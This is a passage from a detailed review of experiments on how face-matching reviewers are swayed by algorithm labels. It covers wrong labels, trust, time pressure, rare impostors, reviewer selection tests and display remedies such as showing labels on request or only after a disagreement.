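Both shifts are smaller than the 0.45 from the first study, and Barragan and colleagues conclude that awareness of errors reduces the bias. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because only the 65% group's shift was reliably smaller and the comparison is between two separate studies. The second study had no group that saw masked faces with labels but no accuracy figure.

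The table also suggests that the improvement did little to help people catch false matches. People accepted 33% of mismatch pairs wrongly labelled "same" when they saw no accuracy figure, 32% with the 95% figure and 29% with the 65% figure. The gap between the two labels narrowed mainly because people accepted more of the mismatch pairs correctly labelled "different", up from 13% without a figure to 21% with the 95% figure and 24% with the 65% figure.

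Even the 95% group gave the labels far less weight than their described accuracy would have justified. For a reviewer with a d' of 1, close to what these groups achieved, the formula from the discussion of accurate systems gives a best shift of 1.2 for labels that are right 65% of the time and 5.9 for labels that are right 95% of the time. The two groups shifted by only 0.16 and 0.25, and this caution happened to be appropriate because the labels were random.

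Before the task, 69% of the volunteers in both labelled groups said they would trust an algorithm to identify a person. Afterwards, that fell to 53% in the 95% group and 45% in the 65% group. Nobody had received feedback, so Barragan and colleagues think people judged the system by comparing its labels with their own impressions. Some of the drop may just reflect a hard or tedious task, since trust also fell from 77% to 68% in the unlabelled group, which was asked about human judgment instead.

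Despite this loss of trust, volunteers still estimated the system's accuracy at roughly the figure they had been told. Random labels would contradict any reviewer on about six of 12 pairs, while a system that was right 95% of the time would contradict a reviewer who was right 68% of the time on about four. Reviewers can easily blame two extra disagreements on their own mistakes, particularly when half of one face is hidden.

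### Good and bad advice on hard pairs

Masks make all faces harder to match. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) instead used two sets of uncovered pairs that differed in difficulty. To choose them, the researchers first asked 162 people to rate 540 pairs, with three people rating each pair. The hard set had 30 pairs that raters were close to "not sure" about, and the normal set had 30 pairs that they were slightly less unsure about. Each set had 24 match pairs and six mismatch pairs.

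The 320 participants, recruited online in five European countries, answered "no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes" to whether the photographs showed the same person. Most then saw a system's suggestion, given as one of the same four answers with a similarity score between 0 and 1, and could change their answer. The researchers made systems that were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time by reversing some of a real system's scores. Each combination of system and set had 20 participants.

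| System's accuracy | Normal set: before | Normal set: after | Hard set: before | Hard set: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% | 66% | 55% | 56% |
| 5% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 38% |

On normal pairs, people gained nine points with the good system and lost only three with the terrible one. On hard pairs, they gained seven and lost 16. These changes are easier to compare as shares, because people had different numbers of answers to gain or lose. On normal pairs, the good system corrected a net 31% of people's mistakes, while the terrible one spoiled 5% of their correct answers. On hard pairs, the good system corrected 17% and the terrible one spoiled 30%.

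This is a stronger form of the claim than the mask experiment could test. When the pairs were hard, people seem to have become worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, rather than simply following every suggestion more often. If they could not see whether the faces matched, they had little to check a suggestion against. Answers to a questionnaire at the end also fit this pattern. People who had judged normal pairs rated the more accurate systems as more useful, whereas people who had judged hard pairs rated the systems much alike.

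These results are uncertain, however, because accuracy varied a great deal between the 20 people in each group, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues report no significance tests for the changes in accuracy. The wrong suggestions were also unusually convincing. The researchers reversed a suggestion by subtracting its score from 1, so a matching pair that the real system had scored at 0.95 appeared with a score of 0.05 and a flat "no". Real errors tend to have scores near the threshold, and a suggestion of "probably not" at 0.45 might have misled fewer people.

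Their measure of influence is also weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. It is positive when people move toward a suggestion that differs clearly from their first answer, and negative whenever they change an answer that was already close to the suggestion. Someone who answered "probably yes", saw a score of 0.95 and changed to "yes" would therefore get −1, the lowest possible value, even though the system's agreement had made them surer. This may be partly why the good system's average influence on normal pairs was only 0.01, although it raised accuracy by nine points.

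In another part of the experiment, the system's accuracy changed from 95% to 50% to 5% during the task. On normal pairs, people lost four points if nobody told them about the changes and one point if a message announced each switch to a new system. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues take this as a sign that people who see a system perform well at first keep trusting it after it gets worse. Fysh and Bindemann had suspected the same in 2018. A three-point difference between groups of 20 people is weak support, and the effect did not appear on hard pairs.

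Labels can also mislead people whose own evidence is good, as Carragher and Hancock found with the system that erred on easy pairs.

### Two, five or ten seconds

People who match faces without a time limit usually answer in five or six seconds. Hua and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they have less time to look. Their 129 volunteers, all US residents, saw 26 pairs for two seconds each, 26 for five and 26 for ten. After each pair disappeared, they answered on a six-point scale from "definitely same" to "definitely different", then answered again with the system's label in view. They knew the system would be right on 92.3% of pairs.

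Across all three time limits, accuracy was 65.3% before people saw the label and 78.9% after. In the table, the accuracy before the label and the gain were calculated from the published averages. The last column is an estimate of how often people switched their answer when the label contradicted it.

| Viewing time | Before the label | After the label | Gain | Answers switched | Disagreements that led to a switch |
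|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% | 49% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% | 51% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% | 47% |

The gain was reliably larger with two seconds than with ten, and people switched between "same" and "different" more often. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on the system, but they point out that hurried people had made more mistakes and so disagreed with it more often. The last column suggests that people switched to the system's answer in about half of all disagreements, whatever the time limit, and that more frequent disagreement explains roughly three quarters of the rise in switching between ten seconds and two. This assumes that people were initially right on about 44% of the wrongly labelled pairs at every time limit, a figure that follows approximately from the published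 results.

Time pressure also did not significantly increase the acceptance of wrong labels, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Wrong labels lowered accuracy, relative to people's first answers, by 44% with a two-second limit, 45% with five seconds and 31% with ten. The drops were larger at the two shorter limits, as predicted, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the comparison used only six pairs of faces and could easily have missed a real increase.

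Hua and colleagues had first run the experiment with an easier face test and found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant despite a large sample. They think people did so well unaided that the labels could do little to improve their accuracy. That explanation is plausible and would fit the claim that labels matter most when people struggle. Still, the result is less secure because it reached significance only on the second attempt.

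The procedure may also have removed the main danger of time pressure. Volunteers looked at the faces before they saw the label, so the label could not make them look less. Hua and colleagues cite research on medical X-rays in which people under time pressure searched the images less when they had an automated aid. A hurried border officer who sees the label and the faces together could also search less. But an officer can usually look at the faces again after a disagreement, and the volunteers could not.

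### Guesses and "definitely" answers

The six-point scale tests the claim more directly, because it records how sure each person was just before the label appeared. When the system was wrong, people changed 33% of their "guess" answers to match it, 15% of their "probably" answers and 6.7% of their "definitely" answers. When the system was right, the figures were 30%, 16% and 6.7%.

These percentages understate how often people gave in, because they include answers that already agreed with the system. For correct labels, the published accuracy at each confidence level makes it possible to exclude those answers. Among the rest, people switched 64–79% of the time if they had guessed, 40–52% if they had answered "probably" and 24–32% if they had answered "definitely". The ranges are wide because the data do not show how the first answers on wrongly labelled pairs divide up, but they do not overlap,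 so people clearly switched less often when they had been more confident.

This is the best support for the claim in these studies, although the researchers did not manipulate how sure people were. People guessed more often on difficult pairs, and the guesses may also have come more often from people who were less confident in general and more inclined to defer. Either pattern could contribute to the gradient.

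The more confident people were, the less likely they were to change their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. About 26% of the initial "definitely" answers were wrong, and correct labels changed at most a third of those. At every confidence level, people would have done better if they had followed the labels more often. For each correct answer they abandoned because of a wrong label, they corrected about 10 wrong guesses, 12 wrong "probably" answers or 14 wrong "definitely" answers.

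### When nearly every pair matches

Impostors are rare at borders, which gives reviewers a reason to expect a match without making any pair of faces harder to compare. A wrong "same" label agrees with that expectation. Kokje and colleagues (2026) tested rare mismatches together with wrong labels in their second experiment. The 78 participants, all in Germany, judged three blocks of 40 pairs. Mismatches made up 50% of one block, 10% of another and 5% of the third. Each block had three wrong labels, and the researchers did not tell participants how common mismatches were or how accurate the system was.

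People leaned toward "match" when mismatches were rare. Kokje and colleagues found no significant effect on overall accuracy or on how much wrong labels reduced it. The table shows their models' estimates of the chance that a typical person judges a typical pair correctly.

| Share of mismatches | Match pairs | Mismatch pairs | Pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 87% | 71% |
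| 10% | 94% | 64% | 64% |
| 5% | 92% | 87% | 77% |

People did as well on mismatches in the 5% block as in the balanced block, but much worse in the 10% block. If rare mismatches were harder to catch, the 5% block should have been the worst. The choice of faces probably explains this result. Kokje and colleagues did not rotate the faces between blocks, and the 10% block had four mismatch pairs and the 5% block had two, so one pair of unusually similar faces could account for all of the lower accuracy in the 10% block.

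The result for wrong labels is even less certain. The interval for the 10% block is consistent with a wrong label being anywhere from less than a third to 11 times as damaging, in terms of odds, as in the balanced block. "No significant effect" here means that the experiment was too imprecise to show whether the damage differed between the blocks.

Earlier studies without labels have produced conflicting results on whether rare mismatches affect accuracy. Kokje and colleagues cite two that found no effect and one, by Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in which people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare. Unlike Kokje and colleagues and the other two studies, Papesh and Goldinger told people after each answer whether it was correct. This feedback might teach people to expect matches, but border officers rarely get it and may never find out that they accepted an impostor.

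### False matches from commercial systems

Barragan and colleagues noted that modern commercial systems would have judged all of their pairs correctly, and they called for tests with errors that real systems make. Edakoth and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same researchers, later ran such a test. They used four commercial algorithms to compare passport-quality photographs of 2,087 people in almost nine million combinations, then picked out pairs of different people whose scores were high enough for an algorithm to declare a match.

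The researchers grouped these false matches by how strict the threshold would have to be to exclude them. At the lower security setting, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 comparisons of different people score as high as these pairs did. At the higher setting, the range is one in 100,000 to one in a million. Within each group, the researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs. The 801 untrained volunteers each judged nine false matches and three pairs showing the same person, all from one algorithm.

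The volunteers saw no labels, scores or other information from the algorithm, so their error rates don't include any effect of labels. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the lower setting, about 10% at the medium setting and 21% at the higher one. Sensitivity fell from 1.81 at the lower setting to 1.24 at the higher one. These results show that people find a stricter system's mistakes harder to catch, because a stranger has to look more like the right person for the algorithm to accept the match.

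Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings can therefore increase risk where an organisation relies on human review. In their discussion, they overstate the drop in detection rates by saying that they fell by more than half. The share of false matches that people caught fell from 91.5% to 79%; it was the share they missed that more than doubled.

Stricter thresholds also leave far fewer errors for reviewers to catch. In ten million comparisons of different people, a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches. At the error rates above, reviewers would accept almost 900 of them. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 would produce 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept a little over 20. Reviewers would miss a larger share of the false matches at the stricter threshold, but far fewer would get past both the algorithm and the reviewer.

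People accepted false matches from some algorithms more often than from others, even though the algorithms' technical accuracy was similar. The published sensitivity and criterion imply that people accepted about 17% of the high-setting false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth. Each figure rests on only three pairs of faces, so a different selection might change the ranking. Still, the results suggest that a buyer who compares only the algorithms' own error rates could miss a difference that matters to reviewers.

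The rates in practice could well be higher, because the photographs were all of good quality and a database of millions would contain closer lookalikes than a set of 2,087 people. Three quarters of the pairs were mismatches, which may also have made volunteers more inclined to answer "different", and they recognised only 67% of the matching pairs.

An algorithm's false match would normally reach the reviewer labelled "same" or an equivalent, because the algorithm has declared a match. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, volunteers using accurate systems behaved roughly as if each label had moved their criterion by 0.3. If a "same" label had that effect here, the share of false matches accepted would rise from 8.5% to about 14% at the lower setting and from 21% to about 31% at the higher one. The increase would be larger at the higher setting even if reviewers gave the label no extra weight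 on the harder faces.

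## Who is most easily swayed

People who see the same labels perform very differently. In the largest study of these differences, the best volunteers made no mistakes with the system's help and the worst was right on only 60% of pairs. It is harder to find out who is most easily misled, because most experiments measure how much people gain from a system that is nearly always right, and the people who gain most may also accept most of its errors.

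### Trust in the system, minus trust in oneself

Carragher and colleagues (2024) began with unpublished answers from 101 volunteers in the 2022 experiments, who had used a system that was right on 97.6% of pairs. After the task, 50 of them said they would prefer a computer's help next time and 51 preferred a person's. Those who preferred the computer had gained 12.9 percentage points from the labels, while the others had gained 5.6. Because the question came last, using the system may have shaped the preference.

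For a new experiment in early 2023, the researchers recruited 160 US residents. Each judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with labels from a simulated system, knowing that it would be right on 95% of pairs. Between the two halves, everyone saw three example labels, one of them wrong, and answered questions about trust. The main measure comes from Lee and Moray's 1994 research on automation. It uses two ratings from 0 to 10:

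relative trust = trust in the system − confidence in one's own ability

The average was 1.6, and individual scores ranged from −5 to 8.

People who do well alone have little room to improve, so Carragher and colleagues expressed most gains as a share of what was possible:

share of possible gain = (aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (100% − unaided accuracy)

By this measure, going from 26 to 33 correct answers out of 40 is a gain of 50%, and so is going from 36 to 38.

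Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, still below the system's 95%. People with higher relative trust gained a larger share of the possible improvement (a rank correlation of 0.32). The correlation was weaker for trust alone (0.18) and for self-confidence (−0.17), but even relative trust accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in people's rankings. Simpler questions gave similar results.

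| Question before the aided half | Median gain, favourable to the system | Median gain, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust the system to help you? | 10 points (130 people) | 6.25 points (30 people) |
| Who will be more accurate, you or the system? | 60% of possible gain (132) | 22% of possible gain (25) |
| Would you prefer a computer or a human partner? | 58% of possible gain (124) | 40% of possible gain (33) |

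All three differences were statistically reliable, although few people gave the unfavourable answers. Even the people who trusted the system did worse on average than they would have by copying it. In 2026, Kokje and colleagues still cited this study as evidence that trusting people benefit more from labels.

### Gaining more and catching less

When a system is right on 95% of pairs, nearly any tendency to follow its labels will raise a person's accuracy. A large gain therefore doesn't show that the person is good at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

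Carragher and colleagues also looked separately at the pairs the system got wrong. Without labels, people who trusted the system and people who did not both judged about 78% of these pairs correctly. With the wrong labels, accuracy fell to 53% among those who trusted the system and to about 67% among those who did not.

This suggests that the people who gained most were also misled most, but the evidence is weak. Each person saw only two wrong labels. On those two pairs, the trusting group averaged 1.06 correct answers and the other group averaged 1.33, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The researchers did not test whether the size of the drop differed between the groups. The drops were 12 points apart, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true difference could be zero.

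Most of the mistakes people made with labels came from overruling correct ones. On average, they made about 3.5 mistakes on 40 pairs, about 0.9 from accepting wrong labels and about 2.6 from overruling correct ones. People accepted 44% of the wrong labels and overruled 7% of the correct ones, but there were 19 times as many correct labels.

Whether trust helps therefore depends on how accurate the system is. In an invented example, a trusting reviewer catches 40% of the system's wrong labels and overrules 2% of its correct ones, while a sceptical reviewer catches 70% and overrules 10%. The table shows their results on 1,000 pairs with a good system and a mediocre one, assuming each reviewer behaves the same way with both.

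| System's accuracy | Trusting: wrong labels accepted | Trusting: all mistakes | Sceptical: wrong labels accepted | Sceptical: all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 49 | 15 | 110 |
| 75% | 150 | 165 | 75 | 150 |

The trusting reviewer is more accurate than the sceptical reviewer with the good system and slightly less accurate with the mediocre system. With either system, the sceptical reviewer lets through half as many of its errors. If the system is good, an employer could reasonably hire the trusting reviewer to get the most correct decisions, or the sceptical reviewer to catch more of the system's errors.

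### Where trust made no difference

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues gave 56 people a ten-item trust questionnaire after the task and found no link between trust and aided accuracy. Trust had a correlation of −0.08 with aided accuracy and −0.04 with the share of possible gain.

With so few people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.27 either way, so the result for the share of possible gain is compatible with the weak correlation of 0.18 that Carragher and colleagues found for trust alone. The results for aided accuracy are harder to reconcile with theirs, because they found a correlation of 0.25.

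One likely reason is that the questionnaires measured different things. Mueller and colleagues adapted theirs from a survey of attitudes to police use of AI and did not subtract self-confidence. Someone can approve of AI in general and still doubt its label for a particular pair of faces. Their system also made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether trusting people accept more wrong labels.

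Demographics haven't predicted who is swayed any better. Howard and colleagues (2020) found that labels had a consistent effect across age, gender and race, although only 11 of the volunteers who saw labels were aged 18 to 25 and 15 were over 65.

### The people who made no mistakes

In the 2023 experiment, 74 of the 160 participants matched or beat the system. Of these, 37 equalled its 95% score, 22 made one mistake and 15 made none. A perfect score required catching both wrong labels and accepting all 38 correct ones.

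Only eight of the 37 people who scored 95% accepted every label. Another eight caught both of the system's errors but overruled two correct labels, and the other 21 must have caught one error and overruled one correct label. A supervisor who looked only at accuracy could not tell the three groups apart.

Fifteen participants scored 100%. If everyone had caught wrong labels and accepted correct ones at the average rates, only three or four would have done so, which suggests that people probably differ in how well they use labels. But those 15 might not all repeat their scores, because someone who makes a mistake on one pair in 20 would still get 40 pairs right about one time in eight.

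Unaided skill also did not set those 15 apart from others who had matched the system. The 15 averaged 86.2% without help, compared with 85.1% for people who scored exactly 95% with labels. Both groups did better unaided than the people who fell short of the system, who averaged 79.2%. Three other participants made no mistakes on their own, but all three made at least one with the system's help.

### How opinions changed after use

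Trust also changed during the session, although nobody received feedback on the 40 aided pairs. Of the 30 people who had not trusted the system beforehand, 14 said afterwards it had helped them. Only six of the 130 who had trusted it said it had not helped. The average trust rating rose from 7.5 to 7.8.

Self-confidence rose by about as much, from 5.9 to 6.3, so average relative trust hardly changed. The number of people who believed they were better than the system rose from 26 before they used it to 36 afterward. Nine of the original 26 changed their minds, but 19 of the other 134 came to believe they were better.

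People could come to think more highly of both the system and themselves. Some may have taken credit for correct answers they owed to the labels. Others may have found the second half easier after practice.

Opinions also seem to depend on when and how researchers ask. Half of the volunteers in 2021 preferred a computer partner, compared with 79% in 2023. Carragher and colleagues suggest that the example labels in the later experiment may have impressed people, or that public attitudes to AI had changed. So a trust questionnaire given only at recruitment could soon be out of date.

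### Does skill protect against wrong labels?

A skilled reviewer has better evidence for challenging a wrong label, but may also be more inclined to overrule a correct one. Neither study of trust establishes which effect matters more, and their results on skill appear to conflict.

Mueller and colleagues found that people who were better at matching faces alone achieved a larger share of their possible improvement (a correlation of 0.37), but in the 2023 experiment better matchers achieved a smaller share (−0.24). The systems' accuracy explains some of this conflict. Copying Mueller and colleagues' error-free system would have given everyone 100% of their possible improvement. Copying the 2023 experiment's 95% accurate system would have produced 38 correct answers out of 40. Someone who got 28 right alone would then have achieved ten of 12 possible improvements (83%), while someone who got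 36 right would have achieved two of four (50%).

Carragher and colleagues used different face pairs in the unaided and aided halves, so people who had been lucky in the unaided half tended to gain less afterwards. Mueller and colleagues avoided that problem by showing each pair twice. But careless participants may have both done badly alone and ignored the system's output, which would make skill and good use of advice seem more closely linked than they are.

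How much a label sways a reviewer depends on both the reviewer's unaided accuracy and how much weight they give the label. In the invented example below, each reviewer starts with no leaning toward "same" or "different". The label then multiplies the odds of the answer it shows by 1.5 or 8, depending on the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Odds multiplied by | Correct without a label | Correct with a correct label | Correct with a wrong label |
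|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, gives the label little weight | 1.5 | 69% | 82% | 54% |
| More skilled, gives the label little weight | 1.5 | 84% | 89% | 79% |
| More skilled, gives the label much weight | 8 | 84% | 98% | 48% |

If two people give a label the same weight, the more skilled one changes fewer answers, catches more wrong labels and overrules fewer correct ones. But a skilled person who gives labels much more weight can be easier to mislead than someone with less skill. No face-matching study with enough wrong labels per person to be informative has reported separately how unaided skill affects how often people accept wrong labels and how often they overrule correct ones.

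### Confidence without much insight

Among ordinary volunteers, self-confidence hardly reflects skill, so it is of little use for selection. In the 2023 experiment, it had no reliable correlation with accuracy, whether people rated themselves before or after the unaided half. After that half, people guessed on average that they had been right on 64% of pairs, when the true figure was 82%.

Most participants (127 of 160) also expected to do worse with the system's help than the system would do alone. Participants knew that it was right on 95% of pairs, but on average they predicted that they would score only 81.5% with its help. They may have expected to overrule correct labels, or they may not have worked out what the 95% figure meant for their own score.

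People with less confidence in themselves do not always rely more on the algorithm. *The Effect of Perceived Task Difficulty on Reliance on Automated Facial Recognition*, a 2023 student thesis from the University of Adelaide, tested this by having some students read that many people easily exceed 90% accuracy and others read that many struggle to exceed 60%. The second group expected a harder task, but both groups moved toward the system's labels by about a quarter of a point per face pair on a six-point scale. The analysis included only 43 students, about a third of the intended number, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

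Doubt about a particular pair may matter more than general self-confidence. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, let 80 people choose whether to see a system's verdict on some pairs. Participants asked for it 26.5% of the time and agreed with it more often than when it appeared automatically, mainly when it was correct. How easily a reviewer is swayed may therefore vary from pair to pair.

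Specialists seem to have better insight into their own accuracy. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared trained examiners with people who have exceptional natural ability, and in both groups more confident judgments tended to be more accurate. Participants made these judgments without labels from an algorithm, so the study doesn't show whether this insight helps them decide when to overrule one.

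### Experiments with professionals

No published journal experiment appears to have compared the face-matching decisions of passport officers, police, forensic examiners or super-recognisers with and without labels or similarity scores. Carragher et al. and Mueller et al. both called for such research in 2024.

In one doctoral experiment, face-matching professionals and novices took a test with AI support. Both groups trusted the system less and performed worse on pairs where its advice was wrong, so expertise did not remove the problem. But those pairs may have been harder, and a drop in both groups does not show that labels swayed them equally.

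UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes tests of court examiners, staff who make quicker checks on documents such as visa applications, super-recognisers and students. The researchers combined human and algorithm judgments after each had assessed the faces separately. The specialists never saw the algorithm's answers, so the results are not evidence of how labels affect them.

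The 2015 study of Australian passport staff was closer to real work, but it did not compare how staff judged the same faces with and without an algorithm's decision. Dror and Wertheim did change the rankings and scores that professionals saw, but only for fingerprints.

Specialists also differ from one another in ways that could affect how much labels sway them. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports that super-recognisers decide quickly, with high confidence and a fairly strong tendency to answer "same". Forensic examiners work slowly, show no such tendency and express confidence more cautiously. Super-recognisers might miss more wrong "same" labels because those labels agree with their tendency, or their confidence might lead them to ignore labels altogether. Participants were tested without algorithm labels, so the results are compatible with either possibility.

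### What a selection test would need

Some employers already test staff for face-matching ability. Australia's passport office introduced such tests for recruitment after finding large differences between its officers, according to Asian Scientist's *Passport Staff Miss One In Seven Fake IDs* (2014). *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) describes harder tests for police, with lookalikes chosen by face recognition software. These tests measure matching ability, but a test of how easily labels sway people would have to compare their answers on wrongly labelled pairs with their answers on equally difficult unlabelled pairs.

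Two wrong labels are far too few to measure how easily one person is swayed. If someone catches one and misses the other, their score is 50%, but it could easily have been 0% or 100% with different faces. To be useful for selection, a test must also give people similar scores when they take it again. The Glasgow test that Carragher and colleagues used has a retest correlation of 0.78 for face-matching ability. No study has published an equivalent figure for susceptibility to wrong labels.

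To estimate roughly how long such a test might have to be, suppose people are right on 78% of difficult pairs without labels and 56% with wrong labels, as in the 2023 experiment. Suppose also that the true drop varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, an invented figure.

| Wrongly labelled pairs per person | Unlabelled comparison pairs | Expected retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
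| 2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.78 |

If people differed twice as much, about 37 pairs of each kind would be enough to reach 0.78. But with a system that is right 95% of the time, getting even 37 wrong labels would take 740 labelled pairs, and getting 150 would take 3,000. A less accurate system would shorten the test, but people might then follow its labels less than they would at work.

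The test would also need to record how often people overrule correct labels. Otherwise it would favour candidates who distrust every label, even if they would do better by following most of them. Responses to wrong "same" and wrong "different" labels would need separate scores, because a reviewer who stops impostors may also turn away many genuine travellers. Employers would have to repeat the test after staff had used the system for some time, since nearly half of the people who distrusted it in the 2023 experiment had changed their minds after 40 pairs.

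## Attempts to reduce the bias

If employers cannot easily select reviewers who resist wrong labels, they can try to change how the system presents its results. Researchers have delayed the label, warned people about errors, added explanations and kept the reviewer's judgment separate from the algorithm's. Most of these remedies also change how people treat correct labels. When a system is accurate, most of its labels are correct, so a remedy that reduces over-reliance can still lower reviewers' overall accuracy.

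### How many errors a remedy must prevent

Suppose an algorithm's labels are correct on a share r of all pairs. A remedy reduces the share of wrong labels that reviewers accept by g percentage points, but raises the share of correct labels that they reject by l points. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − r) × g − r × l

Accuracy rises only if

g / l > r / (1 − r)

With r at 0.925, the right-hand side is 12.3, so the remedy must raise accuracy on wrong labels by more than 12 percentage points for every point it loses on correct ones. In 1,000 pairs, 925 labels are correct and 75 are wrong. Rejecting an extra 1% of the correct labels therefore adds about nine mistakes, while catching an extra 1% of the wrong ones prevents less than one.

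| System's accuracy | Wrong labels in 1,000 pairs | Points to save for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 3 |
| 92.5% | 75 | 12.3 |
| 97.6% | 24 | 41 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 999 |

A remedy that encourages people to doubt labels in general could lead them to overrule more correct ones. The volunteers Carragher and Hancock tested already overruled many correct labels, which was their largest source of error.

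The rule counts all mistakes equally, but many employers would regard a false match as worse than a missed match (deciding that two photographs of one person show different people). Whether this favours a remedy that makes reviewers more sceptical depends on which labels they come to doubt, because a false match can result from accepting a wrong "same" label or from rejecting a correct "different" label. If half the pairs match, the system errs equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, and the remedy affects both labels equally, then the errors it prevents and the errors it causes include the same proportion of false matches. Giving false matches more weight then increases the totals for prevented and caused errors by the same factor, so the break-even ratio stays at 12.3.

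The result changes if the remedy makes people doubt only "same" labels. If a false match costs k times as much as a missed match, the remedy is worthwhile when

k × (share of pairs wrongly labelled "same") × g > (share of pairs correctly labelled "same") × l

Here g and l refer only to "same" labels. The table gives the break-even ratio for a system that is right on 92.5% of match pairs and 92.5% of mismatch pairs.

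| Cost of a false match, relative to a missed match | Half the pairs are mismatches | One pair in 1,000 is a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 12,300 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1,230 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 12.3 |

When impostors are rare, much extra doubt may not be justified, even if missing one would do serious harm. At a ratio of 1,230, a remedy that caught every wrong "same" label would be worthwhile only if it rejected no more than about 0.08% of the correct ones.

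### Labels and percentages on request

A reviewer who sees the label and the faces together may accept the label before comparing the faces properly. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), Kokje and colleagues tested three ways of delaying the system's output. Their participants, all living in Germany, knew that the system could be wrong but not how often. The system was right on 92.5% of pairs in every block, so the break-even ratio of 12.3 applies.

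In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. For half of the pairs, the label appeared with the faces, and for the other half, people could press a key to see it. The researchers varied which pairs were in each half so that every pair appeared under both arrangements.

In the second experiment, 77 people saw the label for every pair. For half of the pairs they also saw a similarity percentage, and for the other half they had to ask for it. The researchers told them that the system labelled anything above 60% a match. People asked for the percentage on 12% of pairs with a correct label and 20% of pairs with a wrong one.

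Neither arrangement reliably changed overall accuracy. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published models, that a typical person's answer matches the system's verdict on a typical pair.

| Experiment and display | Agreed when the verdict was correct | Agreed when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label always shown | 96% | 31% |
| Label requested | 97% | 38% |
| Label available but not requested | 94% | 19% |
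| Percentage always shown | 95% | 35% |
| Percentage requested | 94% | 37% |
| Percentage available but not requested | 96% | 31% |

People who asked for a label tended to follow it. When they did not ask, they agreed with wrong labels much less often, but they also missed the help of some correct ones. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for a label when they are undecided. This is plausible, but it makes the two cases hard to compare, because undecided people make more mistakes anyway and would have made some of the same errors without the label.

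A fairer comparison is between all the pairs with labels on request and all the pairs with labels always shown. In a separate model, showing labels only on request reduced agreement with wrong verdicts from 30% to 23%, and agreement with correct verdicts from 95.6% to 94.9%. Agreement with wrong verdicts thus fell about 10 points for every point lost on correct ones, slightly less than needed to offset the loss. The improvement on wrong verdicts is uncertain, since it was not significant on its own and each person judged only six such pairs under each arrangement.

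If reviewers responded to "same" labels in those proportions and the "different" labels stayed on the screen, offering "same" labels on request would be worthwhile when a false match did at least 1.2 times as much harm as a missed match. This threshold assumes that half the pairs match. With one impostor in 1,000 pairs, a false match would have to do about 1,200 times as much harm.

Kokje and colleagues say that offering percentages on request reduced over-reliance on the label, because people who asked for one were less likely to follow the label. But their model supports this reduction only for correct labels, where following the label would have been right. On wrong labels, average accuracy was highest when people had asked for the percentage, but the difference was not significant. It also disappears in the published model, which accounts for differences between faces and between people.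 In that model, estimated agreement with wrong labels was 37% when people asked for the percentage and 35% when it was always shown.

Kokje and colleagues also compared the two experiments and described similarity percentages as detrimental, because people did worse after asking for a percentage than after asking for a label. The percentages may not have caused the worse performance. Someone who already has a label and asks for more information probably doubts the label, and doubts are likely to arise on pairs where the faces are misleading. To find out whether the percentage does harm, researchers would have to grant a random selection of the requests and compare the answers given with and without it.

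### Labels only after a disagreement

In the third experiment, 86 participants judged 40 pairs of faces without labels, 40 with the label beside the faces, and 40 under a new procedure. In the new procedure, participants first answered unaided, and the system showed its label only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change their answer. They knew how this worked and that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

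The figures below come from the published shares of each kind of answer. The first column shows people's answers under the new procedure before any label appeared.

| | First answer | Label shown with the faces | Label shown only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct verdicts | 89.4% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Agreed with wrong verdicts | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |

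The small difference in overall accuracy between the two displays was not significant, although Kokje and colleagues point out that 93.2% is slightly above the system's own 92.5%. When the label appeared only after a contradiction, people did significantly better if the verdict was correct and significantly worse if it was wrong.

Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people followed the system less under this procedure, based on how often they accepted the labels they saw. When a label contradicted their first answer, people switched to it 59% of the time if it was correct and 16% if it was wrong. Acceptance was much higher when people saw every label, but that figure includes the easy pairs on which they would have agreed with the system anyway. The new procedure showed labels only to people who had just given the opposite answer, so a lower acceptance rate does not mean that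 people had become more sceptical.

The researchers' count of over-reliance has the same problem. It fell from 2.1% of all pairs to 0.9%, but the lower figure leaves out the 1.9% of pairs on which people's first answer already matched a wrong verdict. The label appeared only when the first answer contradicted the verdict, so nobody reconsidered those pairs. With them included, people ended up agreeing with a wrong verdict on 2.8% of pairs, compared with 2.1% when the label was always visible.

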